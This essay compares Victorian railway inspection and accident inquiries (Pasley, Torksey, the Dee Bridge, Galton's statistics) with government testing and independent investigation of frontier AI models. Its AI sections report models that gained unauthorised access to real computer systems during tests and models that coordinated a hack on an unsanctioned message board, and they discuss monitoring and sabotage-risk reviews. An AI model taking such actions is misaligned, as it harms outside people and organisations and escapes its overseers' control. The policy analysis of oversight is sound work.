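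The same article argues that inspection could make railways worse, because a company that knew how little it took to satisfy Pasley could cut its spending from £12,000 a mile to £8,000 and still pass, while passengers took his approval as proof of safety. The writer gave no example of a company that had done this, and the sums look invented for the argument. Pasley was also harder to satisfy than the article suggested. He had kept the line closed in May until the company dealt with the bridges he thought unsafe. His mistake was to trust earthworks and foundations with weaknesses that would not show on a quick visit in dry weather.

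The reorganisation of November 1846 abolished Pasley's post of inspector-general, and he left. Steamindex attributes his removal to the failures on the North British Railway.

### Simmons and the Torksey Viaduct

Three years later an inspector was criticised for being too strict. The Manchester, Sheffield and Lincolnshire Railway had built a viaduct across the River Trent at Torksey, designed by the engineer John Fowler. It used a new arrangement of tubular girders, which are hollow beams of riveted iron plate. Captain John Simmons inspected the viaduct in 1849 and would not accept it.

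Simmons had reason to be careful with iron bridges, because he had investigated the collapse of the Dee Bridge at Chester in 1847. He had also tested a tubular bridge at Conway, in north Wales, by loading it and measuring how far it bent.

When the Institution of Civil Engineers discussed the case, its members sided with Fowler. They objected that an inspector had rejected a qualified engineer's bridge because the design made him uneasy, even though the bridge had passed every practical test. The Railway Commissioners reconsidered when they faced a call for a parliamentary inquiry, and in 1850 they approved the viaduct without requiring any changes.

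The law did not help Simmons much. Section 6 allowed the Board to postpone an opening if the works were incomplete or the working arrangements insufficient, but the viaduct was finished, and a doubtful design did not clearly count as incomplete works. There was also no agreed standard he could show Fowler had broken, so the dispute set one army captain's judgement against that of the country's leading engineers.

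The Board later took a narrower view of the inspecting officer's job. It held that he should check that a structure followed the rules that experience had shown to be necessary for safety. He should not make himself responsible for every new design, or impose rules the engineering profession had not accepted, because that would transfer to him a responsibility Parliament had left with the engineer.

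Relying on accepted practice had practical advantages. Three officers could not have recalculated every unusual bridge in the country, and if they had tried, engineers could have blamed them for any that fell down. But accepted practice offers the least protection when a design is new. The Board explained this approach most fully while defending itself over the worst bridge disaster of the century.

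That bridge crossed the Firth of Tay in Scotland. Steamindex reports that Charles Hutchinson, who inspected it before it opened in 1878, wrote that he would like, if possible, a chance of "observing the effects of a high wind" while a train was crossing. In December 1879 the bridge blew down in a gale with a train on it, and everyone on board died. Hutchinson had identified the right test, but under the Board's doctrine he had no clear ground for keeping a finished bridge closed until the wind was high enough to run it.

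### The postponed openings of 1858

Most inspections involved more ordinary problems. Galton's report on 1858 lists 39 lines or sections of line whose opening the Board postponed because the works or working arrangements were incomplete. They belonged to small local companies and to some of the largest in the country, including the London and North Western, which had five entries. Delays had become a normal part of opening a railway, as 18 of the 29 lines that Galton names as opened or extended during the year also appear in the list of postponements.

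The correspondence over one Irish branch line shows what the inspectors did. The Belfast and County Down Railway had built about 12 miles of single track from Comber to Ballynahinch, and on 18 June 1858 it gave notice that the line was ready. Captain Henry Tyler came to inspect it. In *Reports of Inspections of New Lines of Railway*, Tyler told the department that Comber had no junction signals yet, some fencing and level crossing gates were missing, and in places the rock beside the track was too close to passing carriages. The company's engineer had gone over the line that week and found it less advanced than he expected, so the company withdrew its notice.

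Lieutenant-Colonel William Yolland inspected the line in July and found that the company still had not done everything Tyler had asked for. He also found that the signalman could not see some of the distant signals from his post, and that others needed rehanging so that they would show danger if the wire that worked them broke. The company had also built a level crossing where its Act did not allow one. The Board postponed the opening for a month, then for another month in August after Captain George Ross inspected the line.

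The company had put the level crossing on the wrong road. Two roads met the railway within about 400 yards, and the company had permission for a level crossing on one of them, but it had built a bridge there and put the crossing on the other. The directors told Ross that local people rather preferred the crossing. Ross reported that a bridge under the railway would cost about £1,600 and would be better for the public.

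By 30 August Ross was satisfied with everything except the crossing. On 8 September, almost twelve weeks after the company's notice, the Board wrote that it did "not object" to the opening, provided the company started building a bridge at once. The Board also allowed only one engine on the line at a time, which prevented collisions without elaborate signalling. The company's chairman and secretary had already signed an undertaking to work the line that way.

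A competent engineer would have agreed that almost everything on the inspectors' lists was needed. The exception was an iron bridge near Comber. Tyler thought it very stiff but suggested changing the shape of the bars that took the compression. Yolland noted in July that the company had done nothing about this, but it had made the change by the end of August. Evidently the inspectors could still influence a design after Torksey, as long as the alteration was modest and the company preferred making it to arguing.

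In another case that summer, the Dublin and Belfast Junction Railway, which was already open, had laid a second track beside about ten miles of its existing one. Tyler asked for more signals and for the removal of rock from two cuttings. He also found some beams in bad condition in a nearly ten-year-old wooden viaduct and recommended a thorough examination. The Board had no power to order repairs on a line once it had opened, but the new track gave an inspector a reason to look at the old structure.

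This is good evidence that inspection could make companies finish their railways properly, but it is weaker evidence about inspection during the boom, because each inspector in 1858 had about a third as much new line to inspect as in 1848. The inspectorate had the same powers in 1848, but it would have struggled to send three different officers to one Irish branch line.

### Government testing of AI models before release

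When governments began testing frontier AI models, their legal position was closer to that of Britain's railway inspectors in 1840 than in 1842. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in 2023. The United States followed with its own institute in the Commerce Department, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Staff at both institutes examine models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Both institutes at first relied on companies to give them access voluntarily, whereas a railway inspector in 1840 had a legal right to enter the line.

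In June 2026 a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could have access to the most capable AI models up to 30 days before release, about as long as the notice a railway company gave before opening a new line. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026).

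The government soon showed that it could do more than inspect models. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's title fairly describes the result, in which a company might not legally need a licence but would be unwise to release a model that the government opposed.

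In Britain in 1840, railway companies had to give notice before opening a line, but the Board of Trade could not delay the opening. In the United States in 2026, notice of new models was voluntary, but the government could remove a model from the market under a law written for another purpose. The American arrangement is stronger in an emergency because the Commerce Department could act against models already in use, whereas the Board of Trade could not have closed the North British line when rain exposed its weaknesses.

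The 1842 Act is the better guide to how a government should use such a power. It set out the grounds on which the Board could delay a line's opening, required the Board to give the company the inspector's reasons, and required a new inspection every month for the delay to continue. By 1858 the department was also printing the reports for Parliament, so other companies could learn what an inspector would look for. In November 2026, by contrast, the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without published standards, companies have to guess what the government will object to, and outsiders cannot tell whether it treats companies equally.

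Staffing may be as hard a problem for AI testing as it was for the Railway Department. A rule like that of 1840, which excluded anyone who had recently worked in the industry, would rule out many of the people who best understand how frontier models behave. An institute could instead hire them and keep them away from their former employer's models. It would be harder to stop testers from leaving for the industry, as Coddington did, because the companies can offer them far more money than a government will.

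### When an AI model is complete and ready

To a railway company, "ready for inspection" meant roughly that the track was down, the signals worked and the staff were in place. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is a fixed version that the company intends to release, together with the safeguards that customers will encounter. If the company trains the model further after the test, or changes the filters that block dangerous requests, the testers have examined a different product from the one customers use.

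The section 6 ground about the "establishment for working" the railway would carry over well to AI. A model can be safe enough in one setting and dangerous in another, depending on who watches it and what it can access. Testers could ask how many people respond when a monitoring system raises an alarm, whether they are on duty at night, and whether the company can shut the model down quickly. A company might lack these things because it is in a hurry, which is why the Ballynahinch line lacked signals. A tester does not need to understand the model's inner workings to notice that they are missing.

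The Board let the Ballynahinch branch open on condition that only one engine ran at a time. A government could similarly make approval depend on how a company used its AI model. It could accept the model for answering questions, but require another examination before the company let it run unattended for days or control other computers.

Changes to an AI model after its release are a harder problem, but railways also changed after they opened. In 1871 Parliament extended the opening procedure to additional lines and other new works on existing railways. A company had to call an inspector for a new junction but not to replace a worn rail. An AI law would need a similar boundary. Retraining a model to make it better at hacking or connecting it to a bank's payment system should count as new works, but correcting its spelling should not. Many updates would fall in between, and AI companies would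 make updates far more often than railways built junctions.

It is also less clear when an AI model "opens" than when a railway does. A railway endangered passengers only once it began carrying them, though its construction killed workers. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing, so an inspection just before release would have come too late. For models with dangerous abilities, the company would have to give notice before giving them tools or a possible route to the internet.

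Torksey is the most troubling precedent because the Board responded to it by relying on accepted practice, and frontier AI has little accepted practice to rely on. Each new generation of models can do things that earlier ones could not, and nobody can check a model's design against established rules as Yolland checked a signal. AI testers who confined themselves to accepted practice would pass almost everything, but if they blocked a model because it made them uneasy, they would be in Simmons's position, opposed by the companies' experts.

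Regulations introduced in 1994, and since replaced, took another approach. They required every operator to write a "safety case", a document showing that it had the resources and ability to run safely, and to get it accepted (Office of Rail and Road, *175 years making Britain's railways safer*, 2015). This made each company responsible for explaining its own system, but the regulator still had to be able to judge whether the explanation was good and to insist on a test that the company had left out.

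It would help if a government and the AI companies agreed on those tests, and on what results would delay a release, before any particular model is waiting for release and while nobody knows whose model would be affected. A similar agreement for railways would have given Simmons a standard to cite and allowed Hutchinson to ask to see the bridge in a high wind.

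## Accident investigation without power to compel changes

After an accident on an open line, the Board of Trade could send an inspecting officer to find the cause, but it could only advise the company to make changes.

### The casting at Howden

On 7 August 1840 a train of goods wagons and passenger carriages was travelling from Leeds to Hull. The wagon just behind the engine's tender carried an iron casting of about two and a half tons, part of a weighing machine for the station at Hull. The casting was more than 12 feet long and the wagon only 10. Near Howden, in Yorkshire, the casting fell onto the rails and derailed the carriages behind it. The first five were empty, but the sixth held passengers. Five people died, three at once and two later.

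The Railway Regulation Act became law three days after the crash, so no general law obliged the company to tell the Board about it. Sir Frederic Smith, the first inspector-general of railways, investigated it anyway. His report was the first that an inspector made to the Board, according to *An Early Railway Accident and An Early Railway Policeman* (Trendall, 2026).

Smith questioned the driver, the guard and many of the people who had loaded the casting or seen it on its wagon. The staff either insisted that someone had tied it down or said they could not remember. Jonathan Dunn, a constable in the railway's police, had noticed something hanging over the side of the wagon just before the crash. Afterwards he saw a half-inch rope over the casting, and the metal seemed to have worn through the rope. Smith also happened to meet a civil engineer who had shared a carriage with the people who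 died and thought nobody had tied the casting down.

Smith was unwilling to set the engineer's impression against the staff's definite statements, and his conclusion did not depend on who was right. The truck had a flat floor with only a small ledge round the edge, so only a lashing could have held the casting in place. Either there was no lashing or it was too weak. He found "great and unpardonable neglect" among the people responsible for loading at Selby.

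He recommended frames on wagons to enclose large items. He also wanted the foreman of the goods department to inspect the wagons in person and confirm in writing that he had done so. This would have cost almost nothing, and the written record would have made it harder for staff to forget, after another accident, whether they had tied the load down.

The coroner's inquest heard much of the same evidence. The jury returned a verdict of accidental death, with a deodand, or forfeit, of 50 guineas, and said this sum was too small to express its indignation at the packing of the casting. It also rebuked the directors for running trains on Sundays, which was unrelated to the accident. The jury was angrier than Smith and perhaps closer to public feeling, but its verdict included no instructions on how the company should load its wagons.

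### Inquiries on sufferance

By 1845 the Board had a routine for handling accidents, which Dalhousie described to the Lords, according to UK Parliament's record. Unless an accident was very serious, the Board usually waited for the result of the inquest. If the circumstances seemed unsatisfactory, it sent the inspector-general to inspect the site and report. It then usually wrote to the company, setting out the case and suggesting alterations. Dalhousie regretted that the Board had no authority to go further, but he thought the responsibility this placed on a company was often enough to get the alterations made.

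The inspectors had less legal power than this routine suggests. Captain Galton explained the limits in the Board of Trade's report on the accidents of 1856. The Board could order an inspection of the place where an accident had happened. Anything further, such as questioning a signalman or reading the company's records, was done "on sufferance", meaning the company could refuse. The Board could publish an inspector's findings only by presenting them to Parliament.

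A select committee recommended in 1858 that Parliament give the Board a proper power to inquire into accidents. In February 1861 Thomas Milner Gibson, then president of the Board, told the Commons that he saw no need for this power because, according to Hansard, companies "showed no indisposition to give all the information in their power". He said that if they began to evade inquiries, the government would probably have to ask Parliament for more authority. The inspectors had told him that they had inquired into every accident since the last session.

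So for about twenty years, inspectors could enter the site and talk to staff with the company's consent. Milner Gibson's evidence shows little more than that, because he would have heard about a company that turned an inspector away, but not about one that withheld an awkward document. The witnesses also worked for the company, and an inspector could not put them on oath.

Parliament supplied the missing powers in 1871. That year's Act, reproduced in the Irish Statute Book, let an inspector summon anyone who worked for a railway company, including managers, and demand answers and documents. Anyone who refused without a reasonable excuse faced a penalty of up to £10, plus up to £10 for each day they withheld a document. For serious accidents, the Board could order a formal investigation in open court, with evidence on oath and lawyers or technical experts to assist the inspector. The Board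 had to publish every report on the cause of an accident.

The Act did not let inspectors order improvements, and expressly denied them "any powers of interference in the affairs of any company". Thirty-one years after Howden, an inspector still could not order a company to install a missing junction signal, though he could require a manager to explain why it was missing.

### Seventeen collisions, then five

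The department thought that companies often took its advice. Its best evidence came early, in a February 1842 report reproduced by The Peel Web. In the eight months from August 1840 to the end of March 1841, its officers counted 17 collisions in which a train or engine ran into another ahead of it on the same line. They counted only five in the following nine months.

The officers considered this fall too large to be luck. They credited much of it to precautions that the inspector-general had suggested and companies were adopting more widely. These included fixed signals at stations, better tail-lamps and hand-signals, and closer attention to signals among staff. Companies were also drawing up timetables that kept a proper interval between all trains, including goods trains.

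They were right that chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If the underlying monthly rate of collisions had stayed the same over the 17 months, each of the 22 collisions would have had an 8 in 17 chance of falling in the first eight months, so we would expect about ten in that period. The probability of 17 or more is about 0.4 per cent. This assumes the collisions were independent. The probability would be higher if several happened on one badly run line.

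The fall is more impressive because railways were carrying more passengers each year, so there were probably more trains that could collide in the second period than in the first.

The difference in seasons weakens the case that the department reduced collisions. The first period included all six darker months, from October to March, and the second included only three. A driver is less likely to see a stationary train in time on a winter night or in fog. If collisions were twice as likely in the darker months, the probability of such an uneven split rises to about 2 per cent. That is still low, so season could explain part of the fall but probably not all of it.

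The department also had no comparable figures from before August 1840, which is a harder problem. If that autumn and winter were unusually bad, collisions would have fallen afterwards even without any advice. After seeing the figures, the officers also chose where to divide the 17 months and picked out a kind of accident that had become much rarer. Both choices make the 0.4 per cent look like stronger evidence than it is.

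Even if railways did become safer, companies may have bought better lamps after a winter of collisions without the officers' advice. The officers themselves attributed a fall in misconduct by engine drivers partly to experience and prosecutions. A comparison between companies that had adopted the precautions and those that had not would have been more convincing than national totals. Still, the precautions dealt with exactly this type of collision, so the advice probably helped.

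Advice about brakes had much less effect. The Board sent companies a circular about them in 1844 and raised the subject repeatedly afterwards. In 1856 its inspectors still noted a lack of brakes in seven accidents, two of them very serious. Galton thought most of that year's collisions would not have happened if the drivers could have stopped within three or four hundred yards.

The difference was probably cost and the need for companies to act together. Any company could buy tail-lamps for its own trains. Fitting brakes that worked along a whole train required altering a huge number of carriages, and because companies constantly exchanged carriages, one company could not easily make the change alone.

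### The causes of 71 accidents

Galton's report on 1856 also compiled the inspectors' findings on the causes of accidents. An accident could have several causes, so he separated accidents caused partly by junior staff's negligence from those caused entirely by it.

| Year | Accidents examined | Staff negligence played a part | Staff negligence was the only cause | Pure accident was the only cause |
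|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 35 | 18 | Not given | Not given |
| 1853 | 76 | 28 | Not given | 5 |
| 1854 | 85 | 36 | 3 | 16 |
| 1855 | 94 | 36 | 16 (as main cause) | 10 |
| 1856 | 71 | 27 | 6 | 3 |

The table has no figures for 1841 to 1852 because the department's records contained no analysis of causes for those years, which include the whole of the Railway Mania and most of the building that followed. Inspectors went on investigating accidents, but nobody tallied the causes they found, so at the height of the boom the department could not have told companies which defects caused the most crashes.

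In 1856, a lack of proper signals contributed to 15 of the 71 accidents. Ten happened at facing points, where a train can take the wrong track if the points are badly set. In eight of those, the company had relied on points that were supposed to return to the right position by themselves.

Even when an employee had done something wrong, the inspectors asked why. Near Nantyderry, in Wales, an express left the rails with a broken spring, and a goods train then hit some of its carriages, killing two passengers. The inspector blamed neglect by the driver. But the driver could not read or write, so he could not use the rule book the company had given him, and the company had sent him out because it was short of competent drivers. In Manchester, a man who worked the points and had never been shown his duties turned a passenger train onto the wrong line in the dark. At Denton, the company kept a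 boy of 16 on duty for 15 hours a day.

After a collision at Welwyn, a fireman said that his crew habitually passed the caution signal at 35 or 40 miles an hour. Lieutenant-Colonel George Wynne, who investigated, had found that drivers everywhere ignored caution signals, so punishing one crew would have done little to change the habit. Galton concluded that what companies called negligence was often a practice that managers had known about and tolerated until it caused an accident.

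The inspectors chose which accidents to examine, and as engineers they may have been inclined to look for faults in equipment and organisation. But the examples are specific enough to be persuasive, and a company investigating itself would have had little reason to report most of them.

Inquests were less likely to find this kind of cause. Galton thought them badly suited to railway accidents, which had to be investigated by someone who understood railways. They were also held only when somebody had died. In 1856 only six accidents killed passengers through no fault of their own, and Galton pointed out that bad management was just as often the cause of accidents in which nobody died.

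Inquests had the advantage of being public. Galton wanted to combine this openness with the inspectors' knowledge by having a competent and impartial officer inquire publicly into every important accident and publish the findings quickly. He reasoned that managers were unlikely to expose their own mistakes, and that shareholders usually learned of bad management only when an accident happened.

One objection was that published reports would help injured passengers sue. Galton answered that companies could hardly do worse in front of juries than they already did, and might do better if an inspector found that they could not have prevented the accident. He did not want Parliament to prescribe equipment or methods, because he thought this would hold back improvements and make managers feel less responsible. Much of what he proposed about inquiries became law in 1871, including allowing coroners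 to ask the Board for an expert assistant.

### When the inspector had approved the line

Galton's impartial officer would have belonged to the department that approved new railways. This hardly mattered for most of the accidents of 1856, because the inspectors had no control over how a company ran its trains once the line was open. It mattered much more when something they had approved failed. In 1846 Pasley went to examine flood damage on the North British line, which he had passed as fit to open three months earlier. Hutchinson had approved the Tay Bridge, so any inquiry into its fall had to consider whether the Board's inspection had been good enough.

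An inspector in this position might have to report that he or a close colleague had missed something. Even an honest inspector could be slow to consider that possibility. Galton wrote that really defective track had caused none of the accidents of 1856, and he credited engineers with improving it. He may well have been right, but track was one of the things his fellow inspectors approved.

Britain kept accident investigation and safety approval in the same body into the twenty-first century. The Railway Inspectorate, which became part of the Health and Safety Executive in 1990, investigated accidents, while the Executive approved track layouts and signalling schemes. Critics objected that the Executive might end up investigating itself. After the 1999 Ladbroke Grove crash in London, Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended a separate body. Parliament legislated for one in 2003, and the Rail Accident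 Investigation Branch began work in October 2005.

The Rail Accident Investigation Branch must investigate any accident that kills someone, seriously injures at least five people or causes extensive damage. It can also investigate events that might have become accidents in slightly different circumstances, as it did at Wootton Bassett in 2015. It looks for causes without assigning blame, and it does not prosecute or enforce safety law.

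Like the inspectors of 1840, the Rail Accident Investigation Branch cannot make a railway company change anything, but today a separate regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, has the power to require changes.

### AI investigators who need an invitation

An AI developer's logs can show an investigator what a model wrote, which tools it used and which computers it reached. The engineers who set up the system know much of the rest. Outside investigators have mostly obtained this evidence because a company agreed to share it.

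The best-known of these investigators is METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models and assesses their risks. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the models coordinated on a shared message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. The coordination matters for prevention because a company that expects one model to escape from a test may not watch for several working together.

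Outside scrutiny also helped uncover an incident at Anthropic. In July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it realised that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January.

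Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. That was too many for people to read, but using Claude meant relying on one Claude model to notice misconduct by others.

The same outside firm had built all four of these tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. Besides that mistake, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) identified other causes, including a failure of operational security, the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. This disclosure is some evidence against Galton's doubt that managers would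 expose their own errors, although the company still decided what to publish.

In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in nine of 43 test runs the institute conducted, affecting real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its normal practice then but no longer is. The institute deserves credit for reporting this openly. But an inquiry also has to cover whether the test was safe to run, and the institute is in Pasley's position when it judges its own test.

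METR's other work for companies is closer to checking a safety argument than to investigating an accident, but it shows how much cooperation is possible without compulsion. Anthropic provided internal papers, written answers and interviews with staff for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

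In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

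Someone who read only the public version would therefore have thought too highly of the monitoring. The public learned this because Anthropic, which had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, let METR publish it without redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments, and none altered their conclusions.

METR got better terms for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR was evidently willing to disagree with Anthropic,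 but it still relied on the company for access and had to negotiate the terms.

AI investigators also have less to go on than Smith did at Howden, where he could reason from a worn rope and a flat wagon floor. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), one of the Hugging Face investigators, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. She argues that safety standards cannot develop if everyone must rely on judgements they cannot examine. Publishing the evidence would let other researchers dispute an investigator's explanation, and would eventually make it possible to compile a table of causes like Galton's.

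### Subpoenas and the case for an AI investigator

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, does not need an invitation to investigate. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Its powers to demand documents and testimony are much like those that railway inspectors received in 1871.

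The FTC will use them for a different purpose. It can investigate unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, which may include what a company told its customers about safety, but it might never have to determine why a model broke out of a test. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) notes that demands of this kind help the government gather evidence before possible litigation. A company that expects to end up in court will answer through its lawyers and admit as little as it can. The demand for testimony also came on the day Anthropic was presenting its share offering to investors, when an admission could have been especially expensive.

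To make causes easier to find, Ortega proposes giving a government agency a legal right, after an incident, to test the AI system extensively, examine some of its inner workings and read the relevant documents. The agency could then require every relevant developer, including those that had not had an incident, to improve its safety and security procedures, whereas the Board of Trade could only send the other railway companies a circular. For example, if the agency learned from one developer's incident that a certain kind of test environment was easy to escape from, it could make the others fix theirs too.

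Ortega bases this proposal partly on American aviation, but there the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and the Federal Aviation Administration makes the rules. Ortega's agency would do both. If it also tested models before release, it would eventually have to investigate one it had approved. An AI investigator modelled on the Rail Accident Investigation Branch would avoid this by making recommendations to a separate regulator, which would decide whether to enforce them.

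Some of this can begin without a law. Railway companies let inspectors in for three decades before Parliament obliged them to, and AI companies have shown METR a good deal of confidential material. A company will probably also take advice that it can follow cheaply and alone, such as changing how it connects its tests to the internet. It is less likely to slow down a profitable product or pay for expensive monitoring while its competitors do neither. A regulator would need the power to order every company to take measures like these.

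The law should also settle who chooses the investigator. Even when railway companies could refuse to answer questions, the Board decided which accidents to examine and which officer to send. An AI company that invites an investigator can choose both the incident and the investigator, and need not invite them again. The law should also protect the investigator's right to publish, because companies are most tempted to block publication when the findings are bad.

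Preserving evidence is the most urgent need. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or control the use of AI models and found that fifteen already had commercial technology behind them, but that this readiness depended on the cooperation of the company running the model. Milner Gibson could wait until a railway company refused to help before asking for stronger powers, because the wreck would still be beside the line. An AI developer might routinely delete its logs before anyone outside knew there had been an incident, so a duty to keep them has to be in place beforehand.

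## Research into iron bridges after the Dee Bridge collapse

An accident inquiry usually ended with advice to one company. But after a railway bridge fell at Chester in May 1847, the inquiry raised doubts about more than a hundred others of the same type. Nobody knew how strong these bridges were under fast trains, so the government appointed a commission to find out by experiment.

### Three castings and a wrought-iron chain

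The bridge carried the Chester and Holyhead Railway over the River Dee. Its engineer, Robert Stephenson, said he had built more iron bridges than anyone else in the profession. He first planned five brick arches, but doubted the riverbed would support them and switched to three spans of iron girders, each 98 feet long.

A loaded girder sags, which squeezes its upper part and stretches its lower part. Cast iron resists squeezing well, but it is weak when stretched and breaks without warning. Wrought iron is much stronger when stretched, but it cost more. Stephenson combined the two in what engineers called a trussed girder. Pole explains in *Life of Robert Stephenson* that each girder consisted of three castings bolted end to end. A chain of three long wrought-iron links ran along each side. It lay level with the bottom of the girder in the middle and rose at each end to an anchorage about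 four feet above the top. Screws tightened the chain until it pressed up against the castings, much as the chains of a suspension bridge hold up a road.

*Design Complacency* (Velez, 2013) reports that engineers had used trussed girders since the 1830s, but that the Dee Bridge's spans were nearly ten feet longer than any others of the type. One of the castings cracked before the bridge was finished. Stephenson blamed a manufacturing fault and replaced the casting.

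General Pasley, the inspector-general of railways, examined the bridge on 20 October 1846 and reported it safe. He later told the inquest that he had compared it with a similar bridge over the Ouse at York, which was standing well. The Dee girders were deeper in proportion to their length, so he expected them to stand too. He had not heard about the cracked casting. Pasley also told the jury that he had never thought the wrought-iron bars would do much good. But just after the collapse he had called it "unaccountable" in his diary, so his doubts may have grown with hindsight.

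The Chester and Shrewsbury company began running trains over the bridge that autumn. Painters working underneath measured it sagging between three and five inches under passenger trains. Stephenson and his staff apparently did not know that it moved so much.

On 24 May 1847 Stephenson had five inches of broken stone laid over the timber deck, because cinders from an engine had recently set fire to a Great Western bridge. Estimates of the added weight range from 18 to 25 tons. The first train to cross afterwards left Chester early that evening. As the engine reached the middle of the third span, the driver felt the rails sinking and put on full steam, according to an account reproduced by the University of Liverpool. The engine got across, but the carriages fell 36 feet into the river, and five people died.

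### A weak girder or a derailed tender

Stephenson told the inquest the girder had been strong enough. He thought the tender, the fuel wagon behind the engine, had derailed and struck the girder sideways. Three other leading engineers, Joseph Locke, Charles Vignoles and Thomas Gooch, agreed with him. If they were right, the fault probably lay with the Shrewsbury company's train, not Stephenson's bridge.

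In evidence reprinted in Grace's Guide's *Dee Railway Bridge*, Henry Robertson, the Shrewsbury company's engineer, calculated that two girders could safely carry the equivalent of 37 tons at the centre. The timber deck and the engine already came to nearly 42 tons, and the new stone added another 12.5. The safe load was only a third or a quarter of a girder's breaking load, so these figures don't prove that the bridge had to fall, but they do show that it had lost much of its safety margin before the stone was added. Robertson also said that the physical evidence for a derailment, including a supposedly broken carriage wheel, could be disproved.

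The Railway Commissioners sent Captain Simmons to investigate the collapse. He was 26 and new to the job, so they also appointed James Walker, a former president of the Institution of Civil Engineers. Simmons sent trains over the surviving spans and measured how the girders bent and twisted.

Their report of 15 June rejected the theory that a sideways blow had broken the girder. They found that the bridge would have been strong enough if the cast and wrought iron had shared the load equally, but that this was very hard to achieve, and neither was strong enough alone. They thought that months of loads close to the breaking point had gradually weakened the girder, and that the extra stone and the moving train had then broken it.

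The jury heard the report on the last day of the inquest. It returned a verdict of accidental death but unanimously blamed the girder's lack of strength. It had heard that more than a hundred bridges of the same kind were in use or under construction, and it considered them "all unsafe". The jurors asked for a government inquiry to either condemn the design or establish that it was safe. The coroner said that only their finding on the deaths counted as a verdict, but promised to forward the rest.

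Stephenson eventually conceded much of this. In an encyclopaedia article on iron bridges, quoted by Pole, he explained that a cast-iron girder might break before its wrought-iron truss was carrying half its intended load. He advised engineers to avoid all such combinations.

### A request to every company

On 23 June 1847, a month after the collapse, the Commissioners sent a circular to every railway company in the United Kingdom. According to Hansard, Edward Strutt, their head, told the Commons the next day that it asked each company to list its cast-iron bridges with their dimensions. If there was the slightest doubt about a bridge, the company should support it temporarily at once and run trains over it slowly until the research was finished.

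These were requests, since the railway Acts of 1840 and 1842 did not oblige a company to send in drawings of its bridges, or to prop one up because another company's bridge had fallen. Most companies still replied, and their answers fill the three volumes of the National Archives' *Railway Commissioners Returns and Plans of Iron Bridges*.

Some companies also acted. Thorpe, in *An early railway disaster in the parliamentary papers*, reports that the York bridge was among those propped, and the pockets that held the props are still visible in its abutments. Pasley had judged the Dee Bridge safe because the York bridge stood, but the Dee Bridge's collapse led the York company to prop its own bridge.

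A few days after the circular, the Commissioners published a minute disclaiming all responsibility for iron structures that their inspectors had passed, since the inspectors saw them only superficially and did not control the design. Locke blamed the government, saying that the Admiralty and the Board of Trade cared more about shipping than about passengers and made engineers build spans too wide to be entirely safe. Sir George Clerk, who had been connected with the Board's railway work, replied in the Commons that the engineers alone were responsible, and that they should have refused to build any bridge they thought could not be built safely (Hansard).

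Clerk had a point, but an engineer could refuse only if he knew a bridge was dangerous, and four of the best engineers in the country had defended the Dee Bridge at the inquest.

### Bending bars at Portsmouth

The government appointed the Royal Commission on the Application of Iron to Railway Structures on 27 August 1847. The Railway Commissioners had argued that the experiments needed were beyond any individual's means, and that the country could not wait to learn from accidents. Lord Wrottesley chaired the commission, whose members included the Cambridge professor Robert Willis, the experimenter Eaton Hodgkinson and Captain Henry James of the Royal Engineers. Captain Galton, who later wrote the Railway Department's reports, was secretary.

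James first broke rectangular cast-iron bars with stationary weights. Foundries usually judged their iron by breaking small bars, often an inch square. James found that the thicker a casting was, the further its strength fell below the calculated figure, because thick castings had soft centres. A test on a small bar could therefore overstate a big girder's strength. He concluded that a test bar should be as thick as the casting it represented, and the Commission recommended this.

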